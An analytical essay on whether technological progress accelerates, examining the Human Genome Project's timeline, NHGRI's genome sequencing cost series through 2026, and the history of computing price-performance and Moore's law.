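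The growth was less smooth than he suggests. The amount of finished sequence doubled about every 10 months until June 2000 and about every 17 months after that.

Other reports give different percentages because they count different things. Early in 1999, Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* put the finished share at 7%. In *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001), Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project, recalled that it was under 15% in February 1999. Around that time, public databases held 227 million finished bases, about 8% of the genome, and another 153 million unfinished ones, which brought the total to about 13%.

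### A slow start by design

The project's planners intended to map the chromosomes before sequencing much human DNA. The maps were sets of known landmarks that would show where each stretch of sequence belonged. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*, scientists completed the genetic map in 1994 and the physical map in 1998. They also practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a roundworm, and started pilot sequencing of human DNA only in the mid-1990s.

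The 1993 plan set a target of 80 million bases by September 1998, eight years into the project. The laboratories reached it ten months early, so a total of 3% at halfway was slightly ahead of schedule and gave no one who knew the plan reason to think the project was failing. The planned slow start also makes the project weaker evidence about technology, because a project that spends its first half on preparation will produce results slowly at first and quickly later even if its tools never improve.

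There was real doubt about whether the project would meet its deadline. At the pace of the previous six months, the rest of the genome would have taken about 36 years. JASON called the remaining task "sobering", but rather than assume a constant pace, it calculated the growth needed to meet the deadline: a capacity of 50 million bases a year would have to double every 18 months for seven years. It added that most observers thought this would require significant advances in technology.

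Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* lists the arguments of the project's original opponents, which included that it would endanger smaller research projects and that most of the information would be useless. They also argued, correctly, that the technology to finish in a reasonable time didn't exist, but the planners intended to develop that technology.

The Human Genome Project shows that linear extrapolation from early output can be wrong by decades or centuries. It is much weaker evidence that experts were extrapolating this way.

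### Better machines and bigger budgets

Several changes came together between 1998 and 2000, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to extrapolate.

Older sequencing machines sorted DNA fragments in slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare by hand. Newer ones used thin capillaries and needed less labour. Laboratories also automated the preparation of samples and adopted better enzymes, dyes and software. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) reports that the project was sequencing 1,000 bases a second by January 2000, while the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s managed about 1,000 a day. That is an 86,400-fold increase, but it compares a single laboratory with 20 sequencing centres. Per centre, the increase was about 4,300-fold.

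Budgets grew too. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the combined yearly budget of the sequencing centres funded by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the branch of the National Institutes of Health that Collins ran. It rose from $23 million in 1996 to $71 million in 1998 and $150 million in 2000, doubling every 18 months, and peaked at $199 million in 2002.

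A rough calculation can separate the two causes. In October 1998 the project could finish about 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents each. By November 2002, according to Collins and colleagues, it could finish more than 1,400 million at under 9 cents each. Using these limits as the actual values:

- Capacity rose 15.6-fold, doubling about every 12 months.
- The price per base fell 5.6-fold, halving about every 20 months.
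- The implied spending (capacity times price) rose 2.8-fold, from $45 million to $126 million a year.

At the first growth rate, the 180 million bases finished by October 1998 would have grown to 2.85 billion in April 2003, when the project ended. If spending had stayed at its 1998 level and the price had fallen as before, capacity would have doubled every 20 months, and the project would have finished around the end of 2004. Cheaper sequencing therefore seems to have mattered more than extra money, and it might have been enough to meet the 2005 deadline. But this estimate probably overstates the technology's contribution, because larger budgets paid for the new machines and working at a larger scale lowered the price of each base.

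Output bought with a larger budget isn't evidence that technology speeds itself up. Kurzweil could reply that his mechanism includes rising spending as a technology gets cheaper, but the committee that recommended the project in 1988 called for about $200 million a year, long before sequencing was cheap. In 1997 the National Institutes of Health spent $189 million on the project, of which about $43 million went to sequencing centres. Much of the later increase looks like a planned shift from mapping to sequencing.

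Spending also can't keep doubling every 18 months. If NHGRI's sequencing budget had continued to grow at that rate after 2000, it would have matched the entire 1998 budget of the National Institutes of Health, $13.6 billion, by about 2010. Instead, the sequencing budget had fallen to $60 million by 2020.

The fall in price is better evidence for Kurzweil. Collins wrote that most of the advances in throughput grew out of the project's own earlier achievements, which is close to the idea that each stage supplies the tools for the next. But two prices four years apart aren't enough to tell whether the decline was speeding up. That requires the longer price record kept since 2001.

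### Celera and the working draft

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers launched Celera Genomics, a company that promised to sequence most of the human genome in three years. The public project broke the genome into large pieces, mapped them, then sequenced each piece separately. Celera planned to shred the whole genome at once, sequence the fragments, and use computers to reassemble them from their overlaps.

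Smaglik (1998) reported in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* that scientists in the public project at first insisted they weren't in a race. That autumn they moved their deadline up two years, to 2003, and promised a working draft by 2001. Mark Guyer, an assistant director of NHGRI, told Time that "it would not have happened" without Celera's announcement. Collins accepted that competition was an extra incentive but thought throughput would have increased anyway.

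Both men worked for the public project, so neither is neutral. The budget supports Collins on capacity, because sequencing funds tripled between 1996 and 1998, mostly before Celera existed. Guyer is more convincing about the draft and the new deadline, which followed Celera's announcement within months. A new rival can bring a date forward, but it doesn't create a trend that anyone could project into the next decade.

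Celera's speed depended heavily on the number of machines it had. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that the company used 300 automatic sequencers to produce 14.8 billion bases in nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times. Celera also used the public data, and its paper, *The sequence of the human genome*, reports eightfold coverage for the combined data. Once the new sequencers were on sale, a company with enough capital could finish in months work that had recently seemed to need years.

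The draft also changed the project's method. A laboratory sequences DNA in short overlapping reads, then "finishes" the result by closing gaps and resolving errors. Finishing took up to half the effort at some centres. In February 1999 Collins proposed postponing much of that work and covering 90% of the genome in draft by spring 2000. He estimated that the five largest centres could produce 36 million reads a year, each 500 bases long, with three-quarters of them usable. That comes to 13.5 billion usable bases, or four and a half times the length of the genome, which was enough for a draft.

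The plan required some centres to raise production tenfold within months, although earlier attempts to more than double or triple it in a year had almost always failed. The new machines worked badly at first, and by September 1999 the project was well behind. It then recovered quickly, and the public databases reached 1 billion bases in November 1999 and 2 billion in March 2000.

On 26 June 2000, the day of the announcement, Walgate noted in *Public or private?* that the project had sequenced 87% of the genome but had brought only 24% to the finished standard. The total including drafts had doubled about every six months since February 1999, while the amount of finished sequence had kept doubling about every ten months. The sudden acceleration in the total including drafts came largely from lowering the standard, and a project can get that gain only once.

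### The last 8 percent

If the finished share of the genome had doubled every year, it would have gone from 92% to 100% in about six weeks, but this took 19 years. Strategic Genomics counted only about 7 million more finished bases between May 2004 and March 2006. The remaining stretches were hard to read, often because they repeated the same sequences many times, and the project had left some of them outside its scope. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the missing parts in 2022. Scientific American's *See How Scientists Put Together the Complete Human Genome* (2022) gives the final length as 3,117,275,501 bases.

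The finished sequence of 2003 covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, and the project's leaders said openly that gaps remained, so it would be unfair to call this a missed deadline. But any count towards a fixed total has to level off, and the easy parts tend to come first. A forecaster who extended the curve from 2000 would have correctly predicted when most of the genome would be sequenced, but would have been almost two decades off for the rest.

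### Why a finished project is a biased example

People tell this story because the project succeeded. Any project that is 3% complete halfway through its schedule and still finishes on time must do 97% of its work in the second half, so choosing a project that succeeded guarantees a late surge. Projects that were 3% complete at halfway and then stalled would have looked the same at that point, but speakers on exponential growth don't mention them.

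In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil praised torcetrapib as one of the achievements of the new biology, a heart drug that had done well in mid-stage trials and was due for a record $1 billion of late-stage testing. But a footnote to the published talk says its development stopped in 2006, after too many patients taking it died.

The genome project also had advantages that others may lack. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Managing "Big Science"* attributes its success to a clear goal, a flexible organisation, political support, competition and leadership. The work was also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories could divide it into thousands of similar pieces and work on them in parallel, so doubling the number of machines roughly doubled the output. That isn't true of projects whose steps have to be done in sequence, or whose main obstacle is a question nobody knows how to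 answer.

A fairer sample would include projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Collins and colleagues provide a very small one, a list of five large US government projects from around 1990, compiled to compare costs. Two of the other projects were due in 1999. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with a projected cost of $11 billion, never had a late surge because Congress cancelled it in 1993, when its tunnel was only partly dug. The $30 billion Space Station Freedom became part of the International Space Station, whose partners didn't finish the main assembly until 2011.

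## The price of sequencing a genome since 2001

The Human Genome Project left too few prices to show whether the fall in sequencing costs was accelerating. NHGRI has a longer series, which tracks costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. The cost of a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a drop of about 180,000-fold. NHGRI plots the series next to a line for Moore's law, and by the end the cost of a genome is far below that line. According to *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), a price history by the sequencing-machine maker Complete Genomics, this is the chart most often shown on the industry's slides.

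### What NHGRI counts

The figure of about $95 million for a genome in September 2001 is an estimate, and no centre paid it for a particular genome. NHGRI multiplies the cost of a million bases of raw sequence, then about $5,300, by the amount of sequence a genome needs. It assumes that the machines of the time had to read each of the genome's 3,000 million bases six times on average, to catch errors and fill gaps. The estimate is therefore $5,300 multiplied by 3,000 and then by 6.

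The cost covers labour, administration, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the machines, whose price NHGRI spreads over three years. It excludes quality control, developing new technology, computing equipment and all later analysis. A doctor couldn't use the data that $525 bought without that analysis, which includes piecing the reads together, finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence and working out what the differences mean.

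NHGRI's figure for late 2001 did not cover a finished sequence. At the Human Genome Project's late-2002 price of just under 9 cents per finished base, a whole genome would have cost roughly $260 million, almost three times as much.

NHGRI's definition of a genome also changed in January 2008. Since then, the series has assumed that a reference genome already exists and that the centre only has to compare a new person's DNA with it. Sequencing a species for the first time would take more data. The machines in use since then also produce shorter reads, so most need 30-fold coverage instead of six-fold. The price per base has therefore fallen five times as far as the price per genome, or about 900,000-fold. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures are in current dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly 60% over the period, so the real fall was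 larger.

NHGRI says it plans regular updates, but the copy of the series that Our World in Data archived in July 2026 still ended in 2022. NHGRI gives no reason on its data page. A likely reason is that the series depends on the centres in NHGRI's own sequencing programme, whose budget had fallen a long way since the Human Genome Project.

### Halving times in three periods

The halving time is the number of months divided by the number of times the price halved, which is log₂(starting price ÷ final price). From September 2001 to May 2022 the price halved 17.5 times in 248 months, or once every 14 months. The line for Moore's law on NHGRI's chart halves every 24 months.

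| Period | Price per genome | Fall | Halving time | Fall under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months | 8-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months | 4-fold |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 15-fold | 33 months | 39-fold |
| Whole series | $95.3 million to $525 | 181,000-fold | 14 months | 1,300-fold |

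By 2022 sequencing was about 140 times cheaper than it would have been under Moore's law. All of that lead came from the four years from 2007 to 2011. In the other 16 years and 8 months, the price halved every 26 months on average, slightly slower than Moore's law, and fell about 200-fold rather than 320-fold.

Among the dates in the table, sequencing's lead over Moore's law was largest in October 2011, at about 370-fold, and it has since shrunk by more than half. The decline is hard to see on the chart unless the reader compares the slopes of the two lines, because the gap still looks enormous.

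Popular accounts can overstate sequencing's lead over Moore's law. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reports a 190,000-fold fall in cost, compared with roughly 100-fold under Moore's law over the same period. But doubling every two years for 20.7 years gives about a 1,300-fold improvement, so this comparison overstates the lead more than tenfold.

The result for the early period also depends on which version of Moore's law is used. Between 2001 and 2007, the cost of sequencing fell faster than a 24-month doubling would predict, but more slowly than the 18-month doubling that people often quote would. The choice doesn't change the result for the other two periods.

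The halving time shortened from 20 months to 5, which is acceleration in the strict sense, and then lengthened to 33 months. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been badly wrong at either turning point. In October 2007, it would have put the price four years later at $1.3 million, about 170 times too high. In October 2011, it would have put the price at one dollar by early 2017.

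The price also fell unevenly during the slow period. It dropped from about $4,200 in April 2015 to about $1,200 that October, but from then until May 2022 its halving time was more than five years.

### From Sanger sequencing to massively parallel sequencing

Until late 2007 the centres in NHGRI's series used a method that Frederick Sanger introduced in 1977. In its automated form it works as follows:

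1. An enzyme builds new strands along many copies of one DNA fragment, using a supply of loose bases.
2. A few of the loose bases carry a coloured dye and a chemical change that stops the strand from growing. Each new strand therefore stops at a random point, and its colour identifies its last base.
3. An electric field pulls the strands through a thin capillary, and the shortest come out first.
4. A laser reads the colours in that order, which gives the sequence.

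Each read is 500 to 600 bases long, but every fragment needs its own reaction and its own run through a capillary, so doubling the output takes about twice as many reactions and runs.

The newer machines read huge numbers of fragments together. Several designs competed at first, and the one that came to dominate was developed by Solexa, a British company that Illumina bought in 2007:

1. A technician breaks the DNA into short fragments and fixes them to a glass surface.
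2. An enzyme copies each fragment where it sits, making a cluster of identical strands bright enough for a camera to see.
3. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface. Each strand takes up exactly one, because every base carries a removable block that prevents another from joining.
4. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each spot shows which base joined there.
5. Chemicals strip off the dye and the block, and the cycle repeats for the next base.
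6. A computer works out where each read belongs by matching it to the reference genome.

Each wash and round of photographs adds one base to millions of reads at once, or billions in later machines. In the versions NHGRI describes, the reads were only 75 to 150 bases long, so they needed more coverage and a reference genome. But the cost of a run depends mostly on the washes and photographs, so manufacturers could keep cutting the price per base by packing more fragments onto the surface. This is probably why the price kept falling so fast for nearly four years after the switch.

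The recorded price fell from $7.1 million in October 2007 to $3.1 million in January 2008, partly because NHGRI began basing its figures on parallel sequencers that January. These machines had been on sale since 2005, so the switch brought several years of development into the series at once. If NHGRI had tracked the cheapest method available at each date, the price would probably have started to fall faster a little earlier, and less abruptly.

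The handover is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that when an old method matures, a replacement is usually already working somewhere, but it needed deliberate help. In *More than Moore's Mores*, the historian Joseph November (2018) describes a 2002 meeting at which NHGRI discussed the long-term future of genomics. The conventional view was that refining Sanger sequencing could cut costs 100-fold in five years. Somebody suggested a $1,000 genome, "to great rolling of eyes", as one NHGRI official remembered. An executive at the equipment maker Amersham Biosciences thought miniaturisation might cut the price to $30,000 but that reaching $1,000 would take new technologies. NHGRI then adopted the $1,000 goal and made small grants for promising but risky methods.

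The experts at that meeting overestimated how much refining Sanger sequencing would lower its cost, as it became only 13 times cheaper in the six years to October 2007. They were also too pessimistic about replacing the method, since NHGRI's own figure for the cost of a genome fell below $1,000 in 2019.

### Why the fall slowed after 2011

The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that a laboratory can switch only once from reading fragments separately to reading them all together. After that, manufacturers had to improve the same basic method with denser surfaces, faster cameras and cheaper chemicals. These improvements helped, but none as much as the original switch.

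No newer technology has so far repeated the drop in price that came with parallel sequencing machines. NHGRI put about $90 million into nanopore sequencing, which threads a DNA strand through a tiny hole and identifies the bases from changes in an electric current. Nanopore machines have been on sale for about a decade and can read much longer stretches of DNA, but parallel machines are still the cheapest way to sequence a human genome. PacBio, whose machines also produce long reads, announced a price of under $300 per genome for large-scale customers, with full availability planned for 2026. That is several times the running cost per genome of the cheapest short-read machines.

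Another explanation is that Illumina had little competition. NHGRI records what its centres spend, so if a supplier cuts its costs without lowering its prices, the improvement doesn't appear in the series. In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission challenged Illumina's plan to buy PacBio, alleging that Illumina was trying to protect a monopoly in newer sequencing machines. The companies dropped the deal within weeks. Illumina's patents also kept the machines that Complete Genomics now sells largely out of the US market until 2022.

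Prices fell as rivals to Illumina arrived. Complete Genomics dates Illumina's $1,000 genome to early 2014. In 2023 Complete Genomics launched its own machine with a price below $100 per genome, at about the time Illumina announced a $200 genome. Ultima Genomics, a Californian start-up, followed with a $100 genome in early 2024. Complete Genomics competes with both companies, which is a reason for some caution about its rankings, but the order of events suggests that customers had been paying more than they would have in a competitive market.

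But market power doesn't seem to explain the whole slowdown. If it did, prices should have fallen much faster once competition arrived. Ultima's price fell from $100 in early 2024 to $60 in October 2026, a halving time of about three and a half years. From Illumina's $1,000 to Ultima's $60, prices halved about every 37 months. Complete Genomics treats the $1,000 as the price of chemicals alone. If it also covered some equipment or labour, the price of chemicals fell even more slowly. A lack of competition may have kept prices too high for years, but with or without competition, prices fell more slowly than Moore's law by the suppliers' own figures.

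Other costs also matter more as sequencing chemicals get cheaper. Before sequencing, a technician has to turn each sample into a "library" of fragments that the machine can handle. The University of Wisconsin's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing* lists a $70 charge per sample for this step. If the chemicals for that sample cost $60, making them free would cut the $130 total by less than half.

### The $60 genome and other prices in 2026

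Ultima Genomics (2026) announced the $60 genome and a doubling of its machine's output on 20 October. The machine spins an open silicon wafer under fixed cameras instead of using a sealed glass surface. On its website, the company gives the price as $60 per genome, or $0.60 per billion bases, "based on list price over 4 wafers". Four wafers hold roughly 200 genomes, so the price applies to laboratories with plenty of samples.

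Ultima Genomics (2025) had reached $80 per genome in February 2025, when it raised output to between 10 and 12 billion reads per wafer. Illumina (2026) has published an 18-month plan to raise the output of its NovaSeq X machines by 40%. If it kept the price of a run the same, its $200 genome would then cost about $143. Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade sequencing to the public in August.

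| Product | Advertised price per genome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | October 2026 |
| Complete Genomics DNBSEQ-T20x2 | Under $100 | 2023 |
| Complete Genomics DNBSEQ-T7 | $150 | 2024 |
| Illumina NovaSeq X Plus | $200 | 2024 |
| PacBio, long reads | Under $300 | Planned for 2026 |
| Human Longevity, sold to consumers | $599 | August 2026 |

The $60 is not comparable with the figures in NHGRI's series. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's sequencing centre, runs one of Ultima's machines and describes the $60 as the "raw sequencing reagent cost". It excludes staff, the machine, overheads and sample preparation, all of which belong in NHGRI's figure. If the $60 were added to the series, the price would appear to have fallen from $525 to $60 in 53 months, halving every 17 months, which is once again faster than Moore's law.

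The machine's cost per genome depends heavily on how much it is used. In February, Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised prices starting at $850,000 and a capacity of 30,000 genomes a year for the smaller model. If the smaller model costs $850,000, spreading that price over three years, as NHGRI does, adds about $9 per genome at full capacity and $94 at a tenth of capacity.

University charges give a better idea of the full cost. UMGC charges $3,204 to $4,038 for a wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads, depending on the customer and the speed of service. A genome at 30-fold coverage needs about 330 million reads of 300 bases, so one wafer holds 30 to 36 genomes at $90 to $135 each. With Wisconsin's $70 for the library, the total is $160 to $205 per genome. Compared with NHGRI's $525, this implies that the cost halved every 31 to 39 months, about as fast as in the decade after 2011.

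This check is rough, because universities may subsidise their services and neither price list follows NHGRI's accounting rules. UMGC's wafers also produce about half as much as the new ones, so its price per genome may soon drop. Still, there is no sign in the charges that the rapid decline of 2007 to 2011 has returned.

Genome quality also varies between suppliers. Illumina (2025) compared its own machine with Ultima's previous model and reported that Ultima calculates its accuracy after excluding 4.2% of the genome. On the full benchmark, Illumina found that its machine made six times fewer single-base errors. The size of the difference is uncertain because Illumina competes with Ultima, which has since changed its chemistry. But a supplier can lower its price per genome by accepting poorer data for the difficult parts, which wouldn't be apparent from the price alone.

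### Moore's law as an argument for patience

In 2009 Alan Guttmacher, a senior figure in US genomics, told a meeting of health educators that "we have put Moore's law to shame". November collects similar claims and argues that people in genomics, particularly at NHGRI, kept making them because they persuaded Americans to wait.

NHGRI needed decades of funding from legislators who rarely look beyond the current Congress. In 2011 it said it did not expect noticeable improvements in the effectiveness of healthcare until after 2020, but it could report every year that sequencing had become faster and cheaper. Most Americans had seen computers transform their working lives, so a field that was improving faster than computing seemed worth waiting for.

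November supports this with an example from before Moore's law. In 1959 Robert Ledley, a dentist turned computing pioneer, asked the National Institutes of Health for about $426,000 to run a biomedical computing centre for a year, with sequencing as one of its main activities. The agency turned him down, as it rejected most grand claims about computers at the time. By the 2000s it was funding projects that promised a similar transformation.

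The story shows that attitudes changed, but not that the comparison with Moore's law caused the change. Ledley's proposal was vague, and nobody had yet deciphered the genetic code, so even a sympathetic agency might have rejected it. November documents the statements of NHGRI and its allies in much more detail than the responses of Congress or the public. His account of NHGRI's motives is plausible, and the effect on funding remains a reasonable guess.

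He rejects the view that genomics has made empty promises to the public, and he argues that the talk of speed obscures NHGRI's more important work on standards, shared infrastructure and the open release of data. He also points out that both trends depended on deliberate effort. The semiconductor industry turned Moore's law into a schedule and organised research to meet it, and genomics did something similar with the $1,000 genome. If he is right, the steep part of the curve partly reflects work towards a target, which is a reason to doubt that such a steep fall would continue without that effort.

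The chart still has considerable strengths. NHGRI publishes the numbers, lists what it leaves out, and includes labour, equipment and overheads that manufacturers omit from their advertised prices. No plausible change to the accounting would eliminate the 180,000-fold fall. Even if the omitted work added $5,000 per genome to the 2022 figure and nothing to the 2001 figure, the price would still have fallen about 17,000-fold, far more than Moore's law would predict. NHGRI also kept adding data for a decade after sequencing prices began falling more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

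## Computing power per dollar

The cost of computing has fallen much less steadily than the perfectly regular Moore's law line on NHGRI's chart suggests. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not cost. The amount of calculation a dollar buys also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how well designers use them and what buyers pay. Kurzweil's forecasts rest mainly on this wider measure, price-performance, which researchers have traced back to the days when clerks added up columns by hand.

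### What Moore's law says

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked for the number of components on a chip that would minimize the cost per component. The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi reviewed his reasoning in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding more lowered the cost of each, until too many chips came out faulty. The optimal number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it had doubled roughly every year since 1959, and he projected 65,000 components by 1975.

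In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. He also switched from counting components on the chips with the lowest cost per component to counting them on the most complex chips anyone could make. He divided the growth since 1959 into a 20-fold gain from larger chips, a 32-fold gain from finer features and a 100-fold gain from cleverer circuit design. He expected growth to slow because the gains from circuit design were nearly exhausted.

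Those three factors multiply to 64,000, almost exactly what Moore had predicted in 1965. Tuomi pointed out that the memory chip Moore used as his example for 1975 had about 32,000 components on Moore's own chart. This is a small miss for an exponential forecast, since it means 15 doublings instead of 16 over 16 years.

Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months. According to Moore, a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds, which makes it an estimate of processing power. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months gives about a 10,000-fold increase, compared with about 1,000-fold for doubling every two years.

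Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Two chips with the same clock speed can do very different amounts of work because they may complete different numbers of instructions per cycle. The processor in IBM's first personal computer needed about 12 cycles for an average instruction, while processors when Tuomi was writing could complete several instructions in one cycle.

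### A century of calculating machines

To compare adding machines with mainframes, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec rated them by how much information they delivered per second. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives his formula for computing power:

[6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The top line is roughly the number of bits involved in each operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Memory has little effect because only its logarithm is counted. For a machine with 32-bit words and a memory size of one million, the top line is about 42, and a thousand times more memory would add just 10. The rating therefore depends mostly on the speed of arithmetic, which historians can find or estimate for almost any machine.

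Kurzweil made a similar chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing calculations per second for $1,000. On a logarithmic scale his points curved upwards, and he fitted them with a double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to just over two in 1950 and 14 months in 2000.

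Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices dating from 1850 to 2006. One unit of his index of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated the oldest machines by their addition times, mainframes by broader formulas and recent computers by standard test programs. He calculated cost by adding operating expenses to a yearly charge for the machine, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

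Linking different tests could have let errors build up, so Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index, which is close agreement after more than a century of changing tests. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that an earlier version of the series seems to have had a mislabelled axis, with values about seven powers of ten away from Moravec's. Such an error wouldn't affect the growth rates.

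Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. His rates are continuous, so the halving time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

| Period | Continuous rate of price decline per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
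| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

### Did the growth rate rise?

The two series disagree most about the years before 1950. Kurzweil wrote that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, which would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Nordhaus's rates imply about a 12-fold improvement over the same 40 years, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus found reliable price and performance data for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and he warned of large errors. But the estimates he compared differed by at most a factor of three, far too little to explain the gap.

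Much of the bend in Kurzweil's curve comes from the early decades. In Nordhaus's series, growth jumped in the mid-1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, rather than speeding up gradually over the first half of the century. It then slowed a little in each of the next three decades. Someone using his method in 1985 would have concluded that progress in computing was slowing.

Over longer periods, the post-war data do support Kurzweil. The cost of computing halved every 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and every 13 months from 1980 to 2006. This is acceleration in the strict sense, though it wasn't smooth, and Nordhaus couldn't explain the slower period in the middle.

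The total computing capacity of the world's machines also grew at an increasing rate for a time. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, when the estimates end. The doubling time fell from 16 months to 12. The growth came from both better machines and more of them, so the figures show the combined effect of Kurzweil's two feedback loops.

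The choice of measure also affects the rate. From 1992 to 2002, computing power per dollar grew 62% a year in Nordhaus's index but 52% on WorldBench, a test of ordinary office computers. The US government's price index for computers fell much more slowly than either figure implies. One reason is that most of a computer's price comes from parts other than the processor, and the price of disks, ports and boxes falls more slowly than the price of calculation. In late 2005, for example, Dell sold an $809 computer containing a $218 processor.

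### Tuomi's challenge

Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. He fitted trends to the number of transistors on Intel's processors and found that it doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

Transistor counts on Intel's processors grew too slowly to fit the 18-month version of Moore's law. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. The two-year doubling that Moore proposed in 1975 fits better, since going from 2,250 to 42 million takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24 and a half months. The two-year rule was accurate as a long-run average, though it predicted growth within any particular decade poorly.

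Even the average depends on what the counts include. In 1998 Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, followed a few months later by one with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that had previously sat on separate chips. The trend also depends on how chips are dated. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be plotted at 1976, when it became available, or around 1983, based on the number shipped. Choosing among dates that far apart can make a trend look straighter.

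Kurzweil's case doesn't depend on transistor counts following a single exponential. In his 2001 essay, a year before Tuomi's article, he had called Moore's law only the fifth method of computing to deliver exponential growth and argued that speed per unit of cost was a better measure because it captures every kind of improvement. This is a reasonable answer about transistors, but it doesn't establish a smooth curve, because the price of computing has fallen at least as unevenly, with halving times in Nordhaus's series that range from 11 to 39 months after 1945.

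Tuomi also rejected the popular idea that Moore's law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies kept to the schedule because they expected their rivals to. Mollick (2006) likewise found praise for the law hard to reconcile with its record. That irregular record makes it harder to believe that a fixed timetable drove the whole process, but the law may still have had some influence, because even a loose target can coordinate an industry.

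### Why clock speeds stalled

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could also switch faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and simple arithmetic shows how it worked. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of the voltage, times the switching frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70% of its former size:

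- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- The capacitance and voltage fall to 70%, and the frequency can rise by about 43%.
- Each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power.

The new chip has twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so it runs 43% faster on the same electricity.

Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0), so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice as much heat. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to shortly afterwards.

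Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the number of transistors doubled every 24 months and that the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in that time, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Without the gain in speed, it would double only every two years.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Eight cores can work on eight tasks at once, but they can't speed up a single task in which each step depends on the previous one. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the time to finish one task fell more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks completed per hour kept rising at the old pace until about 2015.

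Graphics processors (GPUs) took the same approach further. They contain thousands of simple arithmetic units, originally designed to draw video game graphics. Machine learning consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which splits easily into independent pieces. Researchers began using GPUs for it around 2010. As Kurzweil would expect, the replacement technology was already in use in a niche, video games.

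But the replacement did not restore the earlier pace. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. They give their rates as logarithms to base 10, under a heading that makes them look like ordinary percentages. Converted to halving times, they are:

| Chips | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, average of four tests | 19 months | 40 months | 21 years |
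| Ordinary processors, whole-number tasks completed per hour | 14 months | 33 months | 6 years |
| GPUs | No data | 25 months (from 2006) | 44 months |

The 21-year figure is partly an oddity, because computing became more expensive after 2015 on one of the four tests, but the other rows also show a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton write in their summary that the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". This contradicts their own estimates for ordinary processors, in which the halving time roughly doubled after 2005.

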